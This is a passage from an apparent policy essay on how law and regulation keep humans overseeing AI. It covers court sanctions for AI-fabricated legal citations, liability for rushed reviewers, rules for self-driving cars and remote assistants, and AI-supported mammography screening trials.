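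Courts punish lawyers partly for how they respond after someone catches the error. In one case that Vaquill describes, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. This gives lawyers a reason to be honest about errors, but it does less to make them check for errors beforehand.

Even lawyers who know a judge is watching don't always check their briefs. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer whose opponents told the court that his brief contained fabricated quotations. He admitted using AI without verifying the citations, and filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. Masnick reports that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American advocacy group, filed a corrected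 brief that contained more fake cases.

The Delaware lawyer led his firm's AI subcommittee. According to Brinsa, the court spared the firm, which had an AI policy and had trained over 200 employees, but made him pay $2,500 himself. That seems fair if the firm had done what it reasonably could. The decision also gives other firms a reason to adopt policies and training, whether or not these lead anyone to open the cited cases.

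### Has the threat of sanctions worked?

The number of new cases in Charlotin's database has started to fall. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, a drop of 19%. The fourth quarter had 117 by November 23, a pace that would bring the full quarter to about 200.

The latest figures are probably too low because Charlotin keeps finding older cases. The database grew by 150 cases between October 10 and November 23, but only 117 cases date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions seem to be older. Late additions would have to be much more common than this to erase the whole decline.

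Meanwhile, lawyers and litigants have been using AI more. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI-assisted drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints researchers examined from Santa Clara County, California, compared with almost none in 2022. If AI-assisted filings grew by 20% while hallucination cases fell by 19%, the number of hallucination cases per AI-assisted filing would have fallen by about a third. Nobody knows how much these filings actually grew. One detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings.

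A lower rate wouldn't show that lawyers check more. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools, and a lawyer who never opens a cited case will file fewer fake ones if the AI invents fewer. Judges may also be missing more errors, since a false description of a real case is harder to spot than a case that doesn't exist. As Charlotin notes, the database doesn't track all the fake citations in court filings, so an error that no court discusses isn't counted.

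Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves would help show whether professional sanctions work, because both groups benefit from better AI but only lawyers have a law license to lose. If sanctions work, the rate of fake citations should fall faster among lawyers. Researchers could measure this rate by taking a random sample of filings and checking every citation with software, such as the free tools that Hicks's organization, the Free Law Project, builds for comparing AI's work with court records. This would also catch fake cases that no judge had noticed. So far, there is little sign of deterrence in the American count for lawyers, which was already far higher by October 2026 than in all of 2025.

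### Fault that depends on control

According to Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026), Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta's 2026 paper on Spanish and French law instead bases blame on whether the reviewer could really control the decision and whether they used that control. The paper lists four conditions: access to the relevant information, a working understanding of the system, a real possibility of contradicting it, and effective power to intervene. Records of the decision help to prove these conditions but don't replace them.

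The clerk who has to clear 60 reports an hour may have the court records, understand the software and be allowed to stop a report. Time isn't on the list, but a clerk with one minute per report arguably has no real possibility of contradicting the AI. That clerk would then not be at fault for approving a bad report, though a clerk who had six minutes and spent them on the phone would be.

Excusing the clerk doesn't automatically make the company or the developer liable. Under Silva Urdaneta's approach, a court must decide who controlled the conditions that mattered and whether the poor oversight caused the harm. The company is the obvious candidate because it set the quota. Five more minutes would let a clerk catch about 63% of the mistakes that get past a one-minute check. Some courts compensate people for a lost chance of avoiding harm, so an applicant who lost $2,000 might receive about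 $1,270. If no clerk could have found the mistake, the lack of time didn't cause the harm, and the applicant would need a claim against someone else, such as the developer.

In a recent Delaware case, a local lawyer had to review a brief with AI-generated authorities in a hurry because it reached him at the last minute, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. A federal magistrate judge found that he and two other lawyers had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions only on the other two. The local lawyer had accepted responsibility despite the rush, which may have helped him.

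Silva Urdaneta's approach might be harsher on the lawyer than on the clerk, because a lawyer can usually refuse to sign or ask the court for more time. Excusing people for being rushed is also risky, because some reviewers will be happy to receive everything late if that protects them when they sign. The excuse is safe only if whoever caused the rush has to answer for it.

### The company's duty to make review possible

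Mayrhofer considers the company's responsibility first. Under the German principles Mayrhofer analyzes, a business has to choose, instruct and supervise its staff carefully, take similar care with its AI systems, and organize how the two work together. It must take measures that are possible and reasonable. Psychological research can help a court decide what is possible. In one experiment, physicians made the right diagnosis about 77% of the time without AI advice but only about 55% when the advice was wrong. They seemed to ignore wrong advice more often if they had formed their own view first, so a company could have reviewers write down an initial judgment before they see the AI's answer.

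Mayrhofer suggests starting with the cost of a measure and the harm it would prevent to decide what is reasonable. Giving the hurried clerk five more minutes costs $1.25 and prevents about $5.18 of harm per report, so the company is careless if it insists on the quota. If the AI's error rate falls from 0.5% to 0.1%, the extra minutes prevent only $1.04 of harm, which is less than they cost. The quota is then reasonable on this test, and an applicant harmed by a missed mistake may get nothing from the company. Strict liability would make the company pay in both cases, but Mayrhofer leaves open whether the law should impose it.

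The applicant also has to find out about the quota, which appears only in the company's records. The EU's abandoned AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to get evidence and prove some claims, but its introductory text suggested that it didn't cover harm from a human decision based on AI advice. Mayrhofer criticizes this exclusion because the human may have no real influence on the decision. The exclusion could also have given companies a reason to add a nominal human sign-off, which might have kept them outside the new rules.

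Htin proposes a similar duty for American deployers, who would be negligent if they assigned a person to oversee an AI without designing the work around what people can do. They would also have to train reviewers to recognize the AI's failures. But some AI systems are useful because they detect patterns that people can't see, and a reviewer couldn't confirm those patterns by looking, however much time or training they had. Htin would make developers responsible for building systems that people can oversee.

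The clerk's own responsibility still serves a purpose when the company has a duty too. A company that has to pay for careless review arrangements has a reason to scrap the quota and to check whether the clerk uses the six minutes. If the clerk spends them on the phone, the company can discipline the clerk for a choice that was the clerk's own.

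## Where do the rules on self-driving vehicles keep a human?

Road law requires a human in a self-driving vehicle mainly while a company is still testing it. Once the company has a permit to carry passengers without a driver, its staff usually work from an office, sometimes in another country, and help only when a car signals for it. Liability for crashes shifts as the human moves from the vehicle to the office. Cars with driver-assistance software still need a driver who watches the road, however good the software is.

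| Arrangement | Who pays the human | Who usually pays when the software causes a crash |
|---|---|---|
| A driver supervises assistance software | Nobody | The driver's insurer, and the maker if a court finds a defect |
| A safety driver sits in a test vehicle | The testing company | The testing company |
| A remote assistant answers the car's questions | The robotaxi company or its contractor | The robotaxi company |
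| Nobody has the job of watching the vehicle | Nobody | The company behind the vehicle, or an insurer |

### The unpaid supervisor

SAE International, an engineering body, sorts driving automation into levels. At level 2, software can steer and brake, but the person in the driver's seat is still legally the driver and has to watch the road. At level 3, the software drives, and the person must take over when alerted. At level 4, the vehicle can drive without a person under set conditions, such as on particular streets or in good weather.

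Moving from level 2 to level 3 can shift most of the cost of a crash from the owner to the maker, even if the software stays the same. Suppose a car's software causes $500 of harm a year when the owner doesn't watch the road. If the maker sells the car as driver assistance, owners take most of the blame and the maker expects to pay 10% of the harm, or $50 a year. If it sells the same car as self-driving, it expects to pay the full $500. Selling it as self-driving makes sense for the maker only if buyers will pay at least $450 a year more to stop watching the road. Otherwise the maker does better to keep the owner formally responsible for supervising the car, even if the owner doesn't do it.

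The maker also has little reason to ensure that drivers actually supervise the car. If a strict attention camera cut the maker's expected liability costs from $50 to $20 a year, but its constant warnings made the car worth $60 a year less to buyers, the maker would leave it out, even though it would prevent $300 of harm a year. Buyers face liability too, but most probably think they already pay attention, so they would see little benefit in the camera. If the maker expected to pay for a third of the harm, the camera would save it $100 a year and be worth including.

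In August 2025, a Florida jury put 33% of the blame for a fatal 2019 crash on Tesla and 67% on the driver. The driver was using Tesla's Autopilot and reached for a phone he had dropped. The car hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The total of about $243 million was nearly twice the full value the jury had placed on the harm. A maker can't predict its average liability from one verdict, though. Two California juries sided with Tesla in Autopilot cases in 2023, and most crashes never reach a jury.

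Few carmakers have moved to level 3. Only one company has a permit to deploy such a car in California, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Liability could explain this, but so could the difficulty of building a car that can safely wait for a distracted person to take over.

Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously only if no one is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A maker therefore can't get a car authorized as self-driving if the car relies on its owner to keep watch. When an authorized feature is driving, the person in the driver's seat generally can't be prosecuted for how the car drives, and a company, usually the maker, answers to the regulator instead. The person must still take over when the car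 signals them to. Under a 2018 law, the insurer compensates victims of a crash caused by a self-driving car and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

The Act also restricts marketing that could make drivers think an unauthorized car drives itself. But a maker can choose not to apply for authorization and leave the owner legally in charge, so makers still have an incentive to stay at level 2. The government planned to have the whole system working in the second half of 2027.

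### The paid supervisor

A company that tests self-driving vehicles pays its safety drivers and, as their employer, usually has to pay for the crashes they fail to prevent. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) expects a test driver to monitor the road, the vehicle and the automated driving system, and to take over immediately when safety requires it.

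In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a dark road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, so the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was the backup. Vasquez was looking at a phone, and Tempe police concluded that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash.

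Vasquez had the means to prevent the harm, unlike a clerk who has to clear 60 reports an hour. But the NTSB also criticized Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about automation complacency. Some months before the crash, Uber had reduced the staff in each test car from two people to one. This saved a wage but removed the colleague who might have told Vasquez to put the phone away. The car had a camera facing the driver, but managers seldom reviewed the recordings.

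In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for a criminal case against Uber. Prosecutors in another county charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the next year. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. The threat of prosecution should make safety drivers more careful, but the company's reason to put a second person in the car or watch the recordings has to come from its liability for damages.

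### California removes the driver in stages

California adopted new rules on April 28, 2026. A company must test with a driver in the vehicle, then without one, before it can apply to offer a commercial service. Each phase requires at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The law firm Covington likewise puts the minimum before driverless commercial service at 100,000 miles for a light vehicle and a million for a heavy one, of which 200,000 must be in California. The Assembly's paper includes only the 50,000 miles with a driver for light vehicles.

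Fifty thousand miles is a weak test of crash safety. If human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles, software with five times that rate would still have a 37% chance of completing 50,000 miles without an injury crash, even if the safety driver never intervened. Its chance of doing the same over 500,000 miles would be less than 1 in 10,000, so the mileage for trucks is a much better test. For cars, more depends on the "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. Covington says the DMV will evaluate the substance of the safety case.

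The DMV also narrowed what companies must report about safety drivers' takeovers. Companies used to report each time the autonomous mode switched off during testing because of a failure or because safe operation required it. They now report only takeovers in response to a system failure. The DMV argued that the old figures included routine and precautionary takeovers and didn't provide "meaningful safety insights". That is a fair criticism of using the figures to rank companies, but takeovers are also among the few public signs of how often a human corrects an AI. The new reports may not include every case in which the software was working normally but made a bad decision.

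California police can now cite the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The citation is a notice, which the company must pass on to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer saw a clear danger. It carries no set fine, as the California State Assembly points out, whereas a human driver would pay a fine and could eventually lose their license. The Assembly's paper gives January 1, 2026, as the start date for these notices, but Covington gives July 1.

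The stronger penalty is a restriction on the permit. Previously, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. Now it can also limit a company's fleet, limit the roads, hours or weather in which its vehicles operate, or order the company to put a test driver or other staff back in the vehicle. The permit rules also require companies to prove they can pay damages, through insurance, a bond or their own funds. This reduces the problem of firms that cause more harm than they can pay for.

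### Under two minutes of help per ride

Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars in February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That's one assistant for about 43 cars, or fewer if some cars were parked. The company was providing over 400,000 rides a week, which works out to less than two minutes of an assistant's time per ride.

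The assistants don't steer. When a car can't determine how to proceed, it sends an assistant a question, and it can reject the advice it gets back. Assistants don't continuously monitor the cars, so they wouldn't count as overseers under Baum and Laux's definition, and they can't catch a mistake that the car hasn't detected.

A remote assistant can also introduce a mistake. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on answers from seven companies, describes an NTSB investigation of a Waymo that relied on wrong information from a remote assistant and then illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. Waymo and the other companies had assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

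All seven companies refused to say how often assistants intervene. Robotaxi companies have an incentive to play down human help, because frequent help would make their cars look less autonomous, whereas employers who use hiring software like to advertise the human in the loop. The secrecy makes it difficult to tell whether a company has enough assistants or whether its cars have stopped needing them.

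About half of Waymo's remote assistants work in the Philippines, and the rest work in Arizona and Michigan. Markey's office found no other company in the group that used assistants abroad. According to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, only a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents can move a stopped Waymo car. Tesla lets its remote staff drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour.

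California's new rules distinguish remote drivers, who do some or all of the driving in real time, from remote assistants, who give the vehicle advice or new goals. Both need a driver's license and training, and must be able to immobilize the vehicle. The Assembly's paper adds that remote "operators", apparently the drivers, must have held a license for three years and have no negligence points on it. Remote drivers of heavy trucks can work only as many hours as ordinary truckers, but the paper mentions no such limit for remote drivers of robotaxis.

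The law doesn't require these people to be in the United States. The DMV confirmed to the Assembly committee that a foreign license counts. Markey objects that someone in Manila may not know American road rules and that signals take longer to arrive from abroad. Waymo's typical delay is 250 milliseconds each way for assistants abroad and 150 for those in the United States. An extra tenth of a second could matter for someone steering a moving car, but it's small compared with the time an assistant needs to look at the scene and answer. Unfamiliar road rules seem the more serious concern, and a test on American rules would address it without moving the jobs. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey wants federal oversight of remote assistance, which has no national standards.

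Many cars can also need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and on one call they were on hold for 53 minutes. California now requires companies to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, with staff who know what the car is doing. This rule forces companies to pay for spare staff, and officials can check compliance more easily than they could with a headcount. However, a prompt answer doesn't guarantee that anybody can move the car.

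### Waymo leaves the freeway

On November 11, 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 and another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo said the construction incidents involved no injuries or collisions. The DMV called the operations an "imminent hazard". Its *Express Terms* (2026), a January draft of the rules, defined that as a substantial likelihood of severe injury unless the authorities restrict operations before an investigation ends.

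A remote assistant seems badly placed to catch this kind of error. If a car mistakes a closed lane for an open one, nothing prompts it to request help. A person watching the road from the driver's seat would probably notice the cones.

California's DMV wants proof that Waymo's cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, according to *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026). Meanwhile, Waymo has paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets and continues freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. Humans have therefore returned to the car only on the roads where the cars made mistakes. Waymo had already halted freeway rides in May over similar incidents and gradually resumed them from late July. The DMV found that the corrections hadn't worked, so Waymo may need to support its next assurances with better evidence.

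On other roads, Waymo's record is much stronger. Over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, the company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Most of those miles were probably on surface streets, since passengers in California could take freeway trips only from November 2025. The distance is too short to measure deaths precisely. American drivers average roughly one death per 80 million miles, so human drivers would have caused only three or four over that distance.

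### A monitor in every robotaxi?

In September 2026, the Minneapolis City Council considered requiring a human monitor in the driver's seat of every robotaxi. The company would have had to pay the monitor at least the minimum wage, according to MPR News' *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions* (2026). Supporters wanted to fill a gap in Minnesota law, which has no specific rules for driverless cars and leaves it unclear who is responsible for a crash. They also wanted to protect the jobs of Uber and Lyft drivers. Council member Jamal Osman argued that drivers spend their earnings locally, while money spent on Waymo rides goes "back to Silicon Valley".

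Waymo's February figures suggest why it called the proposal "a de facto ban". If each car is on the road for 100 hours a week, a monitor who earns $16 an hour would add about $12 to the cost of each ride. Remote assistants would add about 74 cents, even if they all earned $25 an hour. Monitors for the whole fleet would fill about 7,500 full-time jobs, compared with fewer than 300 for the assistants. But a company that has to pay for monitors as well as sensors and software has little chance of undercutting an ordinary taxi. Both sides may have been right about the rule's effect, because it would protect drivers' jobs mainly by keeping robotaxis away.

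The safety case for permanent monitors is weak if the cars perform as well as Waymo's figures indicate. Suppose human drivers would have four injury crashes per million miles. An 82% reduction would leave 0.72, or one every 20 years per car at Waymo's weekly mileage. Monitoring one car for that long would cost about $1.7 million in wages. If monitors prevented a quarter of the injury crashes, each prevented crash would cost nearly $7 million. Most of these crashes are minor. Of the 218 injury crashes reported to the federal regulator since 2021, 183 caused minor injuries and seven caused serious ones, according to the Assembly's paper. Monitors also can't do much about other drivers rear-ending autonomous vehicles, which happens fairly often.

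Even a quarter may be optimistic, because it is very hard to stay alert in a car that almost never crashes. But the calculation leaves out blocked ambulances and passed school buses. It also assumes a mature system in familiar conditions, while Waymo's record comes mostly from places with milder winters than Minneapolis. A newcomer with only 50,000 test miles could be far more dangerous. These are good reasons to require a monitor until a company has driven enough winter miles, but not to require one permanently.

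The council approved the ordinance on October 1, and Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it. Frey called the ordinance a back-door ban and asked for "thoughtful regulation for safety", according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026). An override attempt on October 15 won seven votes, two fewer than it needed. Supporters say they will try again, and neighboring St. Paul has ordered a study that will cover worker protections as well as safety.

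### Trucks

The argument for keeping a human is stronger for heavy trucks because they can do much more damage in a crash. California legislators passed bills to keep human operators in heavy self-driving trucks in 2023 and 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. Newsom called the 2023 bill unnecessary because existing law already gave the state enough authority to regulate the technology, according to *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026). The DMV used that authority in April 2026 to approve rules ending its ban on autonomous trucks. The California Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, have vowed to challenge the rules in court.

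A temporary requirement to keep a human driver costs a developer of self-driving trucks fairly little. American truck drivers cost roughly $1 a mile in pay and benefits, so one driver for California's 500,000 test miles would cost about $500,000. A permanent requirement would remove most of the labor savings that make the trucks worth building. In 2024, Kentucky required a human driver in the heaviest autonomous trucks until July 31, 2026. A fixed end date is simple, but a mileage requirement at least partly accounts for how the trucks perform.

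State rules can also send testing to other states. Many California developers tested their heavy trucks in states such as Texas because they had no legal way to do it at home, according to Carrier Atlas, a trucking site. One developer, Aurora, began driverless freight runs in Texas in the spring of 2025 but put a person back in the driver's seat within weeks, though Texas law didn't require it. Paccar, which built the truck, had asked for this because the vehicle contained prototype parts. Aurora said the observer wouldn't drive and that its system didn't need one to operate safely.

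## Where do medical rules keep a clinician, and what does the clinician add?

Medical law keeps clinicians involved mainly by allowing only licensed people to do certain things, such as read a mammogram, prescribe a drug or refuse to pay for treatment as medically unnecessary. So a hospital or insurer usually can't remove the clinician without a change in the rules, however good its software is. The best evidence of what the clinician adds comes from breast screening, because many European programs have two radiologists read every mammogram and researchers have tested what happens without one of them.

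### One reader instead of two

A Swedish trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported mammography screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. AI-supported screening found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the usual method (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). The rest were interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a clear result, before the next screening or within two years. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer received a clear result.

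The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) reports that after about 80,000 women had been screened, the AI group had needed 46,345 readings and the standard double-reading group 83,231, so the AI group needed 44.3% fewer. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports a 44.2% reduction for the whole trial.

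Nearly all the missing readings were second looks at mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, which made up 92% of the total. A radiologist still read every mammogram and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. Lång and colleagues left that decision to radiologists partly because the law on AI reading alone was uncertain.

The increase in the share of cancers found may overstate the benefit of AI-supported screening. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would probably have been found more than two years later, or never. Finding them early might save some lives but might also lead to treatment that some women didn't need. On interval cancers, the trial shows that AI-supported screening was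 unlikely to be much worse than two radiologists, but the 12% improvement could be due to chance.

### Where the radiologist's time goes

The interim data also show where the remaining readers found cancers. The last column assumes 50 readings an hour, as Lång and colleagues do.

| AI risk score | Women | Readers | Cancers found | Reading time per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | About 100 hours |
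| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | About 4 hours |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | About half an hour |

If a radiologist costs $200 an hour, each cancer found in the lowest group costs about $20,000 in reading time. That could be good value if an early diagnosis saves a life. But some of those six cancers may not have needed a radiologist's reading, because about a quarter of the recalls after a single reading came from symptoms the women reported themselves.

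At the top of the scale, radiologists instead screened out most of the AI's flags. The AI flagged 490 mammograms as extra high risk, and the radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 189, of whom 136 had cancer. Following the AI every time would have meant recalling 301 more women, raising total recalls by 35%. The radiologists' review was clearly meaningful, although some of the 301 may have had cancers that they wrongly dismissed.

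Lång and colleagues tried to use automation bias. They showed radiologists the risk score, expecting it to make them more relaxed about low-risk mammograms and more suspicious of high-risk ones. This helps as long as the scores are right. The researchers warn that evidence of safety could lead radiologists to rely too much on the AI over time.

### Rules for one reader and rules for two

American law requires only one physician to interpret each mammogram. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Quality standards*, that physician must be licensed and specially trained, and the report must name them. American clinics usually have no second reading to drop, so the Swedish method would save them very little.

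European programs could save much more, but their rules mostly stand in the way. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis*, as they stood in July 2026, suggest using two readers, both with AI support. They suggest against using a single reader with AI, though they rate the evidence on this as very weak. The Swedish method falls in between because it kept two readers for the riskiest mammograms. A non-binding Italian recommendation also keeps the second human reader, according to Il Sole 24 Ore.

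Germany requires two independent radiologists to read each screening mammogram, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes. Its program doesn't accept AI as a replacement for either, radiologist Christiane Kuhl told AuntMinnieEurope. Radiologists can still use AI as an aid. In a study of 463,094 women there, screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized trial. It does suggest that a two-reader rule can prevent a program from saving labor with AI while still letting it find more cancers.

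Minimum reading volumes could also affect how many radiologists a program keeps. The European guidelines suggest that each reader handle between 3,500 and 11,000 mammograms a year. A radiologist who now reads 6,000 would read about 3,350 after a 44% cut. To keep everyone above the suggested minimum, the program would need fewer radiologists. The American minimum is much lower, at 960 mammograms over two years.

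### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

In a Spanish trial, AI classified about 70% of mammograms as normal without a radiologist, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. The same 31,301 women also had a standard double reading for comparison, according to an abstract on cancer.fr. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that the AI approach cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 examinations instead of 6.3. It also led to 14.8% more recalls. The share of recalled women who had cancer stayed about the same, according to Allegretto in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*.

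*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes another Swedish trial, which compared AI with pairs of radiologists. One radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists. AI alone found 2% fewer than the pairs, a difference small enough to meet the trial's standard for being no worse. Radiologists still met to decide whom to recall. Given these results and the six cancers in 30,464 low-score mammograms, it is hard to justify having a human read every low-risk image based on the number of cancers this finds.

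Somebody still has to notice when the AI goes wrong. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers tried Google's mammography system at 12 British sites, live cases differed from the earlier test data and the researchers had to recalibrate the system's threshold. A radiologist who reads one image at a time could easily miss a shift like that, but someone who tracks recall and detection rates across thousands of women would have a better chance of noticing it.

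A screening program may be barred from using an AI system that is legal to sell. In September 2026, the Berlin company Vara announced a European certification for AI that reports clearly normal mammograms by itself, according to TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review*. Germany still requires two radiologists to read each screening mammogram.

Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, also wants the rules to change. In March 2026 he said AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" if regulation allowed it, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace...*. Katz would have AI read first and radiologists check only the abnormal results, and he expects major savings. Mohammed Suhail, a San Diego radiologist, replied that AI-only readings would immediately harm and kill patients.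 A U.S. House bill, *119 HR 8526 IH* (2026), would update the federal mammography standards for AI.

At the same event, another hospital executive, David Lubarsky, said his system's AI was wrong about only 3 in 10,000 negative results for women who weren't at high risk. Pairs of radiologists in the Swedish trial's comparison group missed about 18 cancers per 10,000 women, but the researchers followed women for two years to find those cancers, and a hospital that follows patients for less time will count fewer.

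### Malpractice law and the decision to use AI

A physician may buy an AI system partly to share liability for errors. *Market for Artificial Intelligence in Health Care and Compensation for Medical Errors* (Chopard and Musy, 2022) considers physicians who either make a diagnosis themselves or pay for one from an AI, whose producer then shares the cost of any error. Suppose a physician is wrong in 1% of cases, an AI is wrong in 0.8%, and each error costs $100,000 in compensation. The physician expects to pay $1,000 in compensation per case without the AI, but only $400 with it if the producer pays half. Of the $600 saving, $200 comes from fewer errors and $400 from the producer's share.

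In this model, how the two sides split the compensation doesn't affect the quality of the AI, because physicians can see how accurate each product is. Increasing the compensation does lead the maker of the cheaper, less accurate system to improve it. But nobody in the model checks the AI's diagnosis, so the model is more relevant to whether physicians will use AI than to whether they will oversee it.

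Chopard and Musy (2025), in *Optimal Liability Rules for Combined Human-AI Health Care Decisions*, also consider how much care the producer and the physician each take. They find that both have the right incentives under strict liability for the producer combined with fault-based liability for the physician, or under full liability for the physician. The first option resembles what Europe will have if national courts apply ordinary negligence law to doctors and the new product liability rules to developers. The second is simpler for patients, but it works only if the physician can push the producer to improve the product.

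Dai and Singh (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence on Call*, are less optimistic about how physicians will choose. In their model, consulting an AI reduces uncertainty about the right treatment but also changes the physician's liability if the patient is harmed. Physicians may therefore use AI when the treatment is already fairly clear and avoid it in doubtful cases, where it would help most. A plausible reason is that the AI might recommend something unusual in a doubtful case, and the physician could be blamed for either following or ignoring it.

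Payment rules can also reward clinics for using software whether or not it helps. For years, Medicare, the American health program for older people, paid clinics extra to use an earlier generation of software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms. Most clinics adopted it. Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared readings with and without it for more than 300,000 women and found no improvement in accuracy. A fee for a physician's interpretation has a similar weakness, because the clinic usually earns the same for a careful reading as for a hasty one.

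### Disagreeing with the AI in front of a jury

Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. Some read that the radiologist had used no AI, others that the AI had missed the problem too, and others that the AI had found it. In the brain bleed case, 56% sided with the patient when there was no AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 73% when the AI had found it. The figures for cancer were 65%, 64% and 79%. Agreement from the AI therefore gave the radiologist little clear protection, and participants sided with the patient considerably more often when the AI had found what the radiologist missed.

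These results suggest that radiologists will order more tests than they think necessary. The rise from 56% to 73% makes a missed bleed about 30% more expensive for the radiologist, all else equal. A radiologist who used to order another scan when the chance of a bleed was above 2% would now order one above about 1.5%. The patient and the insurer bear most of the cost of the extra scans. Telling the participants how often the AI was wrong tended to help the radiologist, so a hospital that keeps records of its AI's false alarms could reduce the pressure to order them. The participants read short written cases and didn't deliberate, so real juries may behave differently.

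The Swedish results may not fully carry over to the United States. Swedish patients can get compensation for avoidable injuries from an insurance scheme without proving that a doctor was careless, so a Swedish radiologist has less to fear from dismissing an AI's warning than an American one. American radiologists might have recalled many more of the 301 women whom the Swedish radiologists sent home.

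Jurors also seem to care whether a radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI's answer. In a 2026 follow-up, about three-quarters of participants blamed a radiologist who had looked at the scan only once, with the AI's answer available, but only about half blamed one who had first read it without the AI. The Swedish radiologists worked in roughly this second way, looking at each mammogram before they saw the AI's marks. A first look takes paid time, but here the law might reward the kind of review that catches errors, provided the hospital can prove it happened.

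### When the AI is wrong

Bauer cites a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Because this is a share of errors rather than an error rate, it can be high even if AI reduces total errors. For example, if AI cut a clinician's errors from ten to four per hundred scans, and two of those four came from trusting the AI, patients would still be better off.

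Other experiments measured what happens when the AI gives wrong advice. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists sorted mammograms into standard categories with suggestions from a supposed AI. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. These results suggest that the Swedish trial was sensible to let only radiologists with more than two years' experience read alone.

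Physicians trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 AI-trained physicians in Pakistan written cases with advice from a chatbot. Those who saw deliberate errors in half the cases scored 73%, compared with 85% for those who saw only correct advice. The experiment shows how much bad advice can mislead physicians, but it doesn't measure how often this would happen in practice, because real systems are wrong much less often.

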